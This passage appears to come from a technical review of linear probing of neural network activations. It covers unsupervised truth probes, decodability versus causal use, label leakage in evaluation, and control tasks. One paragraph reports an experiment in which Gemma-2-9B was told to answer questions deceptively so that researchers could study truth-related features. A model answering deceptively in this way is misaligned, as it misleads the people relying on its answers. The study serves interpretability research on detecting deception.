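2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and rescale each group by its standard deviation. This removes the most obvious difference within a pair, which is the answer at the end.
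3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If the two probabilities for a pair are p₊ and p₋, the loss is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

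Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions, although the hope was that few features other than knowledge would. For example, suppose a probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with more than ten words, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, but the probe sorts questions by length. A second theorem uses a version of the loss that treats p and 1 − p alike. Any probe can then be turned into any other classifier without changing the loss, by replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of every question on which the two classifiers disagree.

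These proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked the language model Chinchilla-70B about the sentiment of film reviews and randomly appended "Banana" to half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for all the unsupervised methods they tried. The standard methods k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, detected the appended word instead. CCS did so perfectly in a substantial number of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment.

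It isn't obvious how CCS could detect the appended word, since both texts in a pair end with the same one. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to combined features like the exclusive-or. Let a be 1 for the text that calls the review positive and −1 for the text that calls it negative, let t be 1 if the review really is positive and −1 if not, and let c be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The text is true when a and t agree, so the product at encodes truth. If k is the direction for truth and r the direction for the exclusive-or of the answer and the word, a simplified version of their account is

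h = au + cv + atk + acr

Subtracting the activations of the second text from those of the first gives 2u + 2tk + 2cr. The appended word's own direction, v, cancels out. Normalisation removes 2u, which is the same for every pair, and leaves 2tk + 2cr. If k and r are perpendicular and r is longer than k, the direction of greatest variance separates "Banana" from "Shed".

CCS tends to choose the same direction because its loss rewards variance indirectly. Once both groups have a mean of zero, the variance of the difference between the two texts' projections, X and Y, is E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY). This variance is large when the projections are far from zero, as the loss's second term requires, and when they have opposite signs, as the loss's first term requires.

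Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation. They average the two texts in each pair, which cancels every term containing a and leaves cv. A clustering algorithm can use these averages to group the pairs by the appended word. They then normalise each group separately. Within a group c is constant, so subtracting the mean removes 2cr as well as 2u, and only the truth term 2tk remains. In tests with random words on Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81. A logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94.

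Cluster normalisation can fail if the model also represents the sentiment of a review independently of the answer that follows. The averages will then contain a term for t, and the clusters could follow the sentiment itself, in which case normalisation would remove the signal that the probe is meant to find. As Laurito and colleagues acknowledge, the method also cannot separate the model's knowledge from what it represents a character as believing.

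Distracting features remain a problem in newer tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements that had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political stance. Most methods sorted the statements by stance even when the prompt specified correctness. No technique they tried, including probes trained with labels on an easier task, was reliable across their tests.

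A probe trained on task labels can ignore even a prominent distracting feature if that feature is unrelated to the label and there are enough examples. This is why logistic regression did so much better on the random-word data. The accuracy of an unsupervised probe reflects both decodability and prominence. Cluster normalisation improved this accuracy without changing the model or using labels, mainly by making a competing feature less prominent.

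### Decodable but not used

Barez and colleagues point out that a model's later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. To test whether they use it, researchers have to intervene on the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for probes that detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They used transcoders, which approximate part of each layer's computation as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's choice of next token. They then removed the features that contributed only to the probe, only to the output, or to both.

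The results for Gemma-2-2B are below. Each cell gives the probe's mean score after the removal, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only removed | Output-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
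| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60% without changing any next token. Removing about 350 output-only features changed every next token and hardly affected the score. The sentiment score fell so far that it changed sign. The reasoning probe's scores for these prompts were already negative, and removing its features moved them only about a quarter of the way to zero. The split was weakest for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered that score by 29% and changed a quarter of the outputs, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93% and changed two thirds of them. The truthfulness score thus depends largely on features the model also uses to choose its next token.

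In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing probe-only features never changed the output, while removing output-only features always did. The truthfulness result for this model is weak evidence because the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 probe-only features.

These results are strong evidence that much of a probe's score can come from features with no effect on the next token, but weaker evidence that the model does not use the concept. Palit and colleagues sorted the features by whether they contributed to the probe or to the output, so we should expect some separation between the two effects. The next token is also a narrow measure of use. A model that has detected a toxic quotation might continue the current sentence in the same way but respond differently later. Removing the features that contributed to both the probe and the output changed between 17% and 67%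 of the outputs, depending on the concept, which is some evidence that the model does use it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the features most aligned with a single truth probe were mostly not the ones that most affected the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked its internal features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features near the top of both rankings reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Across five resamples of the data, the averages were 10.5%,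 5.9% and 1.0%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers, but less than the features that ranked highly on both lists.

An intervention can also fail because it targets the wrong direction. LDA, for example, can give weight to activations that only help to cancel noise. Moving along the LDA weights changes those activations too, which a real change of label would not do. The model may then respond oddly or not at all, even if it uses the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small transformer, where unregularised linear regression probes decoded their target but intervening on their directions did not have the expected effect. The directions of regularised probes agreed closely with those found by a search based on interventions. Other studies steer the model along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of random directions.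 Others, such as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), check whether the geometry behind a perfectly accurate probe has any causal role.

A network can also use information that a linear probe cannot decode. In the artificial task of Ravichander and colleagues, the network encodes each string as a separate list of activations and must decide whether the two first letters match. A linear probe given both lists can only add a number computed from one string to a number computed from the other, so it cannot reproduce an exclusive-or. The network's later layers can solve the task from the same lists because they are not limited to weighted sums.

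### How training changes decodability

Decodability does not establish that a network uses a feature, but training a network to use a feature usually makes it easier to decode. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained image classifiers to recognise one of the three, then trained linear probes on the upper layers to decode each of them. Compared with an untrained network, the target feature became more decodable unless it was already at the maximum, while the other two became less decodable but stayed above chance. This partial suppression of the other features can also help a probe for the target, because variation in irrelevant features adds to the spread within each class.

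Probe accuracy was often high before training. In an untrained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. On another dataset, where small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger letter, probes on the same layer identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A network with random weights has not learned to use any feature, so high accuracy alone cannot show that training made a feature important.

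A feature can also become less decodable even though it predicts the label perfectly. When shape and colour always went together, so that either was enough to solve the task, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. In each pair of features, the networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. In a separate experiment with lists of binary numbers, networks sometimes suppressed a feature in favour of one that was less reliable but easier to extract.

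*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents finetuning a strong model on a weaker model's labels as a way to increase the saliency of a concept. Linear probes trained with correct labels on the strong model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. After the researchers finetuned the model on the weaker model's labels, which contained errors, new probes trained with correct labels reached 78%. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels instead gave 82%.

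The rise from 72% to 78% is good evidence that the correct answers became more linearly decodable. They may not have become more prominent, because the best probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how much of the variation they account for. The finetuned model may well use the task's answer to produce its output, since finetuning trained it to do so, but the evidence for this comes from the training and the model's outputs, not the probe. When a probe is trained with labels, a rise in its held-out accuracy is direct evidence only that the property is more linearly decodable from the changed representation.

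## Separation that fits the examples

The simplest misleading gain comes from random labels. If someone labels statements by tossing a coin, no probe can predict the labels of new statements better than chance, but a hyperplane may still separate the labelled statements perfectly. If someone then uses the labels to change the activations, a probe can even appear to succeed on statements it never trained on.

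### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

With two labels, n points have 2ⁿ possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a hyperplane can separate. The count is the same for any n points in general position in p dimensions, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to p + 1 points on a hyperplane. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always meet this condition.

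Let L(n, p) be the count for hyperplanes with a bias. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for hyperplanes through the origin, and the same steps work here:

1. Take a separable labelling of n points and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift of the hyperplane puts the point on either side, so both of its labels work. Otherwise only one label works.
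2. A hyperplane that has to pass through a given point has one degree of freedom fewer. Both labels therefore work for L(n, p − 1) of the old labellings.
3. It follows that L(n + 1, p) = L(n, p) + L(n, p − 1). Starting from a single point, which has two labellings, this gives

L(n, p) = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. If n is at most p + 1, the bracket covers every possible choice from n − 1 items and adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so a hyperplane can separate all 2ⁿ labellings. If n = 2(p + 1), the bracket covers exactly half of the choices, so a hyperplane can separate half of the labellings.

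In two dimensions, a line can separate three points under all 8 labellings and four points under 14 of 16. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the exclusive-or pattern and its reverse. A line can separate six points under 32 of 64 labellings. The six training statements in the first section are in general position, so a line would have had an even chance of separating them even if their labels had come from coin flips.

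Language models have far more dimensions. A LLaMA-2-13B layer has 5,120, enough for a hyperplane to separate 1,500 examples in general position however they are labelled. Perfect accuracy on those training examples is therefore no evidence of any signal in the labels. The share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate falls to one half at 10,242 examples. The drop is abrupt, from about 99% at 10,000 examples to below 1% at 10,500.

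Cover also considered what perfect separation implies about a new point. The point is ambiguous if one separating hyperplane puts it on the "true" side and another on the "false" side. By the first step of the proof, this happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the point, so the share of separable labellings that leave it ambiguous is L(n, p − 1)/L(n, p). With 1,500 examples in 5,120 dimensions, the share is 100%. When n is well above 2p, the share is roughly p/(n − p), so reducing it to 10% in the same number of dimensions takes about 56,000 examples.

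Real probes need far fewer examples because real labels are not random. Cover's calculation does not account for points clustering by class, or for training methods that tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. These two factors, not the mere existence of a separating hyperplane, are why a difference-of-means probe can do well with about a hundred examples per class when the classes are far apart.

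Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, report that labelled activations in language models are often nearly linearly separable, which makes the penalty on large weights important. They used validation data to choose its strength separately for each model, layer and concept. This raised test accuracy at the best layer by about 3 percentage points on average compared with a fixed penalty.

When there are too many examples for a linear probe to separate, adding dimensions can make them separable. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves that a wide enough two-layer network with random weights will, with high probability, make any finite set of distinct points linearly separable under any labels. The proof requires a width that grows as a power of the number of points, though the paper cites other results suggesting that a number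 of neurons roughly proportional to the number of points is enough. The random layers don't have to be fitted to the labels, because the added dimensions let the probe fit whatever labels it is given.

### A shift built from coin flips

Testing on new examples normally exposes this kind of fit, since a probe trained on coin-flip labels will score about 50% on new statements with coin-flip labels. The test fails if the labels also helped to produce the new activations. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each statement, records y = +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and changes the activations h to

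h′ = h + (c/2) y v

where v is an arbitrary direction of length 1 and c sets the size of the shift. Suppose also that the activations have a variance of 1 along v and that this variation is uncorrelated with the variation in other directions.

Before the shift, the two classes have the same distribution, so D is zero. The shift moves their means c apart along v, so D becomes c. A probe with weights v then has an accuracy of Φ(c/2), as for any two normal classes at that distance. For c = 4, this is 98%.

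The researcher now splits the shifted statements at random, trains a probe on one part and tests it on the other. A probe that finds v exactly will score about 98% on these "held-out" statements. Finding v exactly takes many examples, but a difference-of-means probe trained on 1,500 statements would score about 93% if all 5,120 activations were uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Both probes score 50% on new, unshifted statements.

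The classes are four standard deviations apart in the shifted data, and the probe correctly learns to separate them, so neither the probe nor the random split is at fault. The problem is that the researcher must know a new statement's label before shifting it, so the probe's prediction adds no information. More examples, a stronger penalty or repeated random splits would not reveal this.

A shift of this kind can also make a useful probe worse. Suppose the original classes have D = 2, so the best probe is 84% accurate, and the researcher adds a label-built shift with c = 2 in a perpendicular direction. D rises to √8, and accuracy on the shifted examples rises to 92%. But the best probe for the shifted data gives equal weight to the real difference and the artificial one. On unshifted examples the artificial direction only adds noise, so accuracy falls from 84% to 76%.

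### Where the labels get in

Labels can leak into a test in three places:

- At test time, when the procedure needs an example's label to compute its activations.
- In fitting the transformation, when the test examples were among those used to fit it.
- In choosing the layer, prompt or settings, when someone picks the option with the best test score.

The coin-flip shift leaks labels at test time. Normalising each class separately would too, as would wording the prompt differently for true and false statements. The random rotations by Avidan and colleagues also used the test labels, but only to study the geometry. A simple check is to run the whole procedure on an unlabelled example, because if it can't run without the label, its accuracy doesn't measure prediction.

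A leak in fitting the transformation is harder to notice, because the finished transformation can run without labels. In *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) demonstrated such a leak with a simulation for researchers who classify brain scans. They generated 80 samples for each of two classes, with 20,000 features of independent random noise per sample. They kept only the features whose class means differed by more than 0.10 and trained a linear classifier on those. Test accuracy was 91% when they selected the features using the whole dataset, but between 45% and 56% when they used only the training samples.

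The selection was fairly lenient. With 80 samples per class, the difference between two class means of pure noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, so about half of the features should pass by chance. Each test sample slightly influenced which features passed, so it tended to lie on its own class's side in those features, and the classifier could add up thousands of these small advantages. A significance test would not have caught the error, since by their calculation any accuracy above 62.5% would be significant at the 1% level.

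Neuroscientists call this double dipping or circular analysis. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe it as using the same data first to define what to test and then to test it. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues cite a review that found it in at least 42% of the brain-imaging studies published in high-impact journals in 2008. According to Makin and Orban de Xivry, selection does no harm if the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect. Keeping the activations with the greatest total variance meets this condition, because the variance is computed without labels. Choosing activations by how well they separate the classes uses the labels, so it fails the condition unless the test examples are excluded from the selection.

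Fitting a transformation to the labels does not always inflate the score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent the correctness of answers, uses partial least squares to find a few directions in the activations that are related to the label. The paper compares fixing the number of directions at eight with nested cross-validation, which chooses the number using only the training data. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.910 with the fixed number and 0.905 with nested cross-validation. For GPT-2-Large, nested cross-validation scored higher, 0.788 against 0.761. Both differences were well within the variation between test folds.

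Nested cross-validation uses two loops. The outer loop sets aside one part of the data at a time for testing. The inner loop splits the remaining data again to compare layers, penalties or transformations. The researcher then fits the best-scoring option to all of the remaining data and scores it once on the part set aside. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this to 444 programming tasks. Over 50 outer splits, the inner loop chose layer 30 most often, but only 16 times, followed by layer 29 with 13. The neighbouring layers performed about equally well, so chance largely determined which one was chosen.

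Picking the layer with the best test score makes this chance variation look like a gain. Suppose the probes at 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent across layers, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. With 1,000 test examples, it would be about 2.6 points too high. The inflation should be smaller in practice, because probes at neighbouring layers tend to misclassify the same examples.

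Measurements of this inflation vary widely. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of electrical brain activity, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer chosen on test data beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes twelve layers of each model, the average inflation was only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In a setting like the second, layer selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gain from a new prompt or transformation, but it could explain a gain of one or two points.

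Another solution is to make all choices on the training set and test on separate datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for probes on a 32-layer model, using cross-validation within the training data to pick the layer. Prompts should also be chosen on the training set. A researcher who tries twenty questions after each passage and reports the one with the best test score has indirectly used the test labels to build the representation.

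### Networks trained on shuffled labels

A network can also learn to separate examples by meaningless labels during its own training. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with half of the training labels randomly permuted, in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. Their main results are for VGG-16, a deep image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used no regularisation and trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data, until the network gave almost every training image its assigned label, which it could do for the randomly labelled images only by memorising them.

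They then compared four sets of examples:

- Unpermuted examples are training images that kept their correct labels.
- Permuted examples are training images with random labels, grouped by those random labels.
- Restored examples are the same images as the permuted ones, grouped by their correct labels.
- Test examples are images the network never trained on, grouped by their correct labels.

Some permuted images received their correct label by chance, and Stephenson and colleagues deliberately kept them in the set. Without them, the random labels would have carried a little information, because the label "dog" would have guaranteed that the image did not show a dog.

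Manifold capacity measures class separation by extending Cover's count of linearly separable labellings from points to classes. The activations for one class form a cloud of points, or manifold. Suppose there are P clouds in N dimensions, and each whole cloud gets one of two labels at random. A hyperplane can separate the two groups of clouds for most labellings when P is small relative to N, and for few when P is large. The capacity is the ratio P/N at which a hyperplane can separate the groups for about half of the labellings. Capacity is higher when the clouds are smaller, have fewer dimensions and have less correlated centres.

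For single points the capacity is 2, as in Cover's result. If each class consists of M points with nothing in common, separating P classes is as hard as separating PM unrelated points. Setting PM equal to 2N gives a capacity of 2/M. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 images per class, so the lowest possible capacity was 0.04.

At the point in training when the network was most accurate on test images, the capacity of the permuted examples was still close to 0.04, although the network had been training on those labels from the start. The capacity of the restored and test examples rose towards the later layers. So the network still represented a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" much like other cats.

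By the end of training, the capacity of the permuted examples had risen sharply in the later layers, because the network now grouped these images by their random labels. The capacity of the restored examples, which are the same images with the same activations, had fallen below its earlier level in those layers. The network had therefore gained separation for the random labels and lost it for the correct ones. Test examples followed a similar pattern to the restored ones. The early layers hardly changed and still grouped even the memorised images by their true class.

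An intervention supports the conclusion that the memorisation was mostly in the later layers. Stephenson and colleagues took the fully trained network and reset only its last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. The resulting network's test accuracy was more than 90% of the original network's best.

The delay before memorisation comes from how training updates the last layer. Each weight changes partly according to the difference between the average activation of examples that share a label and the average over all examples. Correctly labelled cats have features in common, so their contributions add up. Images that share a random label have no common features, so their contributions largely cancel, more completely in larger datasets. Early training therefore follows the correct labels, and the network starts to fit individual images only after it has learned most of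 what it can from them.

Stephenson and colleagues did not train separate probes. Suppose someone divides their permuted images into two groups, trains a probe for the random labels on the late activations of one group, and tests it on the other. Their results suggest that the probe would score well above chance, because the network was trained on both groups and has pulled together images from both that share a random label. On new images with random labels, the probe could only score 1%, which is chance for 100 classes. The same problem arises when a researcher finetunes a language model on a labelled dataset and then splits that dataset to train and test a probe.

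A measure that needs no probe has the same problem. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure based on manifold capacity for language models, partly because probes can overestimate separability in high dimensions and this measure requires no training. This is an advantage when the network has not trained on the labels in question. But in the image classifiers, capacity rose for the permuted examples because the network itself had fitted their labels.

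It isn't clear how much of this carries over to ordinary finetuning. The results were similar for two other image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, but on the larger dataset Tiny ImageNet the network memorised only some of the random labels even after 1,000 passes. A language model finetuned for a few passes would probably memorise less. A researcher can check for memorisation by comparing probe accuracy on the finetuning examples with accuracy on unseen examples from the same source, where a large gap indicates memorisation.

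### What held-out examples rule out

If the labels carry no signal, expected accuracy on properly held-out examples is 50% for two equally common classes, however far apart the training examples lie. A single test can still differ from 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for 100 independent test examples and 1.6 for 1,000. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues cite work in which classifiers reached as much as 70% on small datasets with uninformative labels.

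The examples also have to be independent of one another. Suppose a dataset contains two paraphrases of each statement, and a single coin flip sets the label for both. A random split will put one paraphrase in the training set and the other in the test set for many pairs. A probe can then predict the test paraphrase's label from its similarity to the training paraphrase. Keeping each pair together when splitting the data removes this advantage.

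A held-out gain is therefore good evidence that the probe has found a real regularity, but weaker evidence about where that regularity comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found brain areas that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights. A probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance, even in cross-validation. A random network's activations still depend on the words in the input, and some words are more common in positive reviews or in negative ones.

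In the brain-activity models, the largest advantage of an intermediate layer over the output layer was 0.202 when the layer was chosen on validation data. A copy of the same model with random weights followed the same curve across layers. The advantage held on new data, but it came from the network's design and not from anything learned in training.

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its flaws. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the held-out statements will have the same difference, and a transformation that makes length easier to decode will raise held-out accuracy. *Excess Separability*, which uses probes to look for benchmark questions that a model saw in training, therefore requires two comparisons, one with a task that has randomised labels and one with the best classifier that can be built from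 surface differences between the two sets of questions.

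## Random-label controls and what they must repeat

A random-label control trains the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the property of interest. If the probe does almost as well on them as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. Most such controls randomise only the probe's labels. That is enough for an ordinary network's activations, but if someone used the real labels to build the representation, the control must also rebuild the representation with the random labels.

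### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known version is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed for probes of parts of speech. They probed ELMo, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. The real task is to give each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The control task works as follows:

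1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, giving common tags a higher chance.
3. Apply that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in every sentence.
4. Train a probe on these tags and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

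Each word keeps the same random tag throughout because no probe could predict a tag drawn anew for every occurrence. Testing on held-out examples already shows whether a probe has memorised single examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but 426 of those scored below 10% on test examples. A probe that memorises words can still score well on held-out sentences, since most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The control task measures how accurate a probe can become by memorising words.

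| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, limited to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The unrestricted neural network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the unrestricted linear probe on the real tags, but more than 20 points more accurate on the control task. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. Restricting either probe to ten dimensions raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not help the neural network.

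Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare representations. Their baseline passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained network, which mixes in information from the surrounding words without having learned anything about grammar. The results for linear probes were:

| Representation | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
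| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is slightly less accurate than one on its first layer and hardly more accurate than one on the untrained baseline. But word identity is hardest to recover from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the other two representations rely more on word identity, while a probe on the second layer has to use what ELMo learned about grammar.

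This is plausible, but higher selectivity does not establish it, because selectivity also rises when a representation simply loses information about word identity. For example, a transformation that made words harder to tell apart could lower control-task accuracy by ten points and leave accuracy on the real tags unchanged. Selectivity would then rise by ten points, even though the parts of speech were no easier to decode.

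Control tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If a sentence occurs only once, the probe can't memorize its label and reuse it later, so the researcher has to find some other feature that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning. The probes predict which states count as successes, and success rates vary by position. One control shuffles the labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but makes individual outcomes random. All 50 probes from the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. They must therefore distinguish between states at the same position.

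*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not apply to its character-counting probes, because counting characters does not offer the word-to-label associations that control tasks are meant to detect. Even if that is right, it rules out only one form of memorisation by the probe. A random-label control would still be needed if the labels had also shaped the representation.

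### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question why researchers should penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at lookup, even though lookup is useful for the real task.

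Their case for the most accurate probe comes from information theory. Let T be the tag and R the representation. The entropy H(T) measures the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and the mutual information I(T; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces it. If a probe's average loss on new examples is ℓ bits, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − ℓ

A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, no matter how complex the probe is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding it.

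Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the two do differ, because the loss has separate parts:

ℓ = H(T) − I(T; R) + K

Here K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones given R. The loss can fall because the representation holds more information or because the probe has learned to use that information better, and comparing two losses does not show which happened.

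Pimentel and colleagues propose a different control, which keeps the real labels and replaces the representation with a simpler one, such as a fixed embedding for each word. By this measure, multilingual BERT held more information about parts of speech than ordinary word embeddings in only 5 of 11 languages. Some estimated gains were negative. Under their assumptions the true gain cannot be negative, so the probes had evidently not extracted all the available information.

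Zhu and Rudzicz show that this control and the control task have nearly the same theoretical error, but their experiments are less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They point out that accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion agree no better. Still, with correlations this low, the choice of criterion could easily change which probe a researcher selects.

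For class separation, though, the ease of extracting the information matters, rather than the amount. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction is a legitimate subject for probing and call for a rigorous definition, but they don't offer one.

Another objection is that a control task measures more than the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a control task on the language model GPT-2, then reset the model's weights to random values and ran it again. They tested two ordinary probes and a method that learns 200 artificial tokens, places them before the input, and reads the tag from the model's prediction.

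| Method | Control task, pretrained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Neural network | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Always guessing the most common tag gives 6.6% accuracy. If control-task accuracy depended only on the probe's capacity, it would have been about the same for both versions of GPT-2. The two standard checks also give conflicting results for prompting. On the pretrained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the random model it hardly beats guessing even on the real tags, which suggests that it can learn very little without a pretrained model.

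Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already depended on this effect, since the same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on the control task across representations. Selectivity is therefore a property of a probe and a representation together. It is still a useful measure of how much that combination can memorise, but a researcher who changes the representation has to run the control task again.

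### Counting the labels a probe needs

Description-length probing measures how much training a probe needs, as well as how accurate it becomes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe it as a communication problem. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and the simplest method, called the online code, works like this:

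1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for true or false.
2. The sender and the receiver each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of q costs −log₂ q bits: 0.15 bits if q is 0.9, and 3.3 bits if q is 0.1.
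4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent and continue with a larger block, until the receiver has every label.

The total is the codelength. If the probe learns the task from a few labels, it predicts the later blocks well and the code is short. If it needs most of the dataset to reach the same accuracy, many labels will already have taken more bits to send, so the code is longer. Voita and Titov also tested a code that includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results.

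Voita and Titov's neural-network probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%) when it used ELMo's embedding layer, which encodes each word without the rest of the sentence. But the control labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real tags. The difference was larger on the first layer above the embeddings, where the control labels took 515 kilobits and the real tags 96. Voita and Titov repeated the embedding-layer comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the real tags took fewer bits to transmit in all ten.

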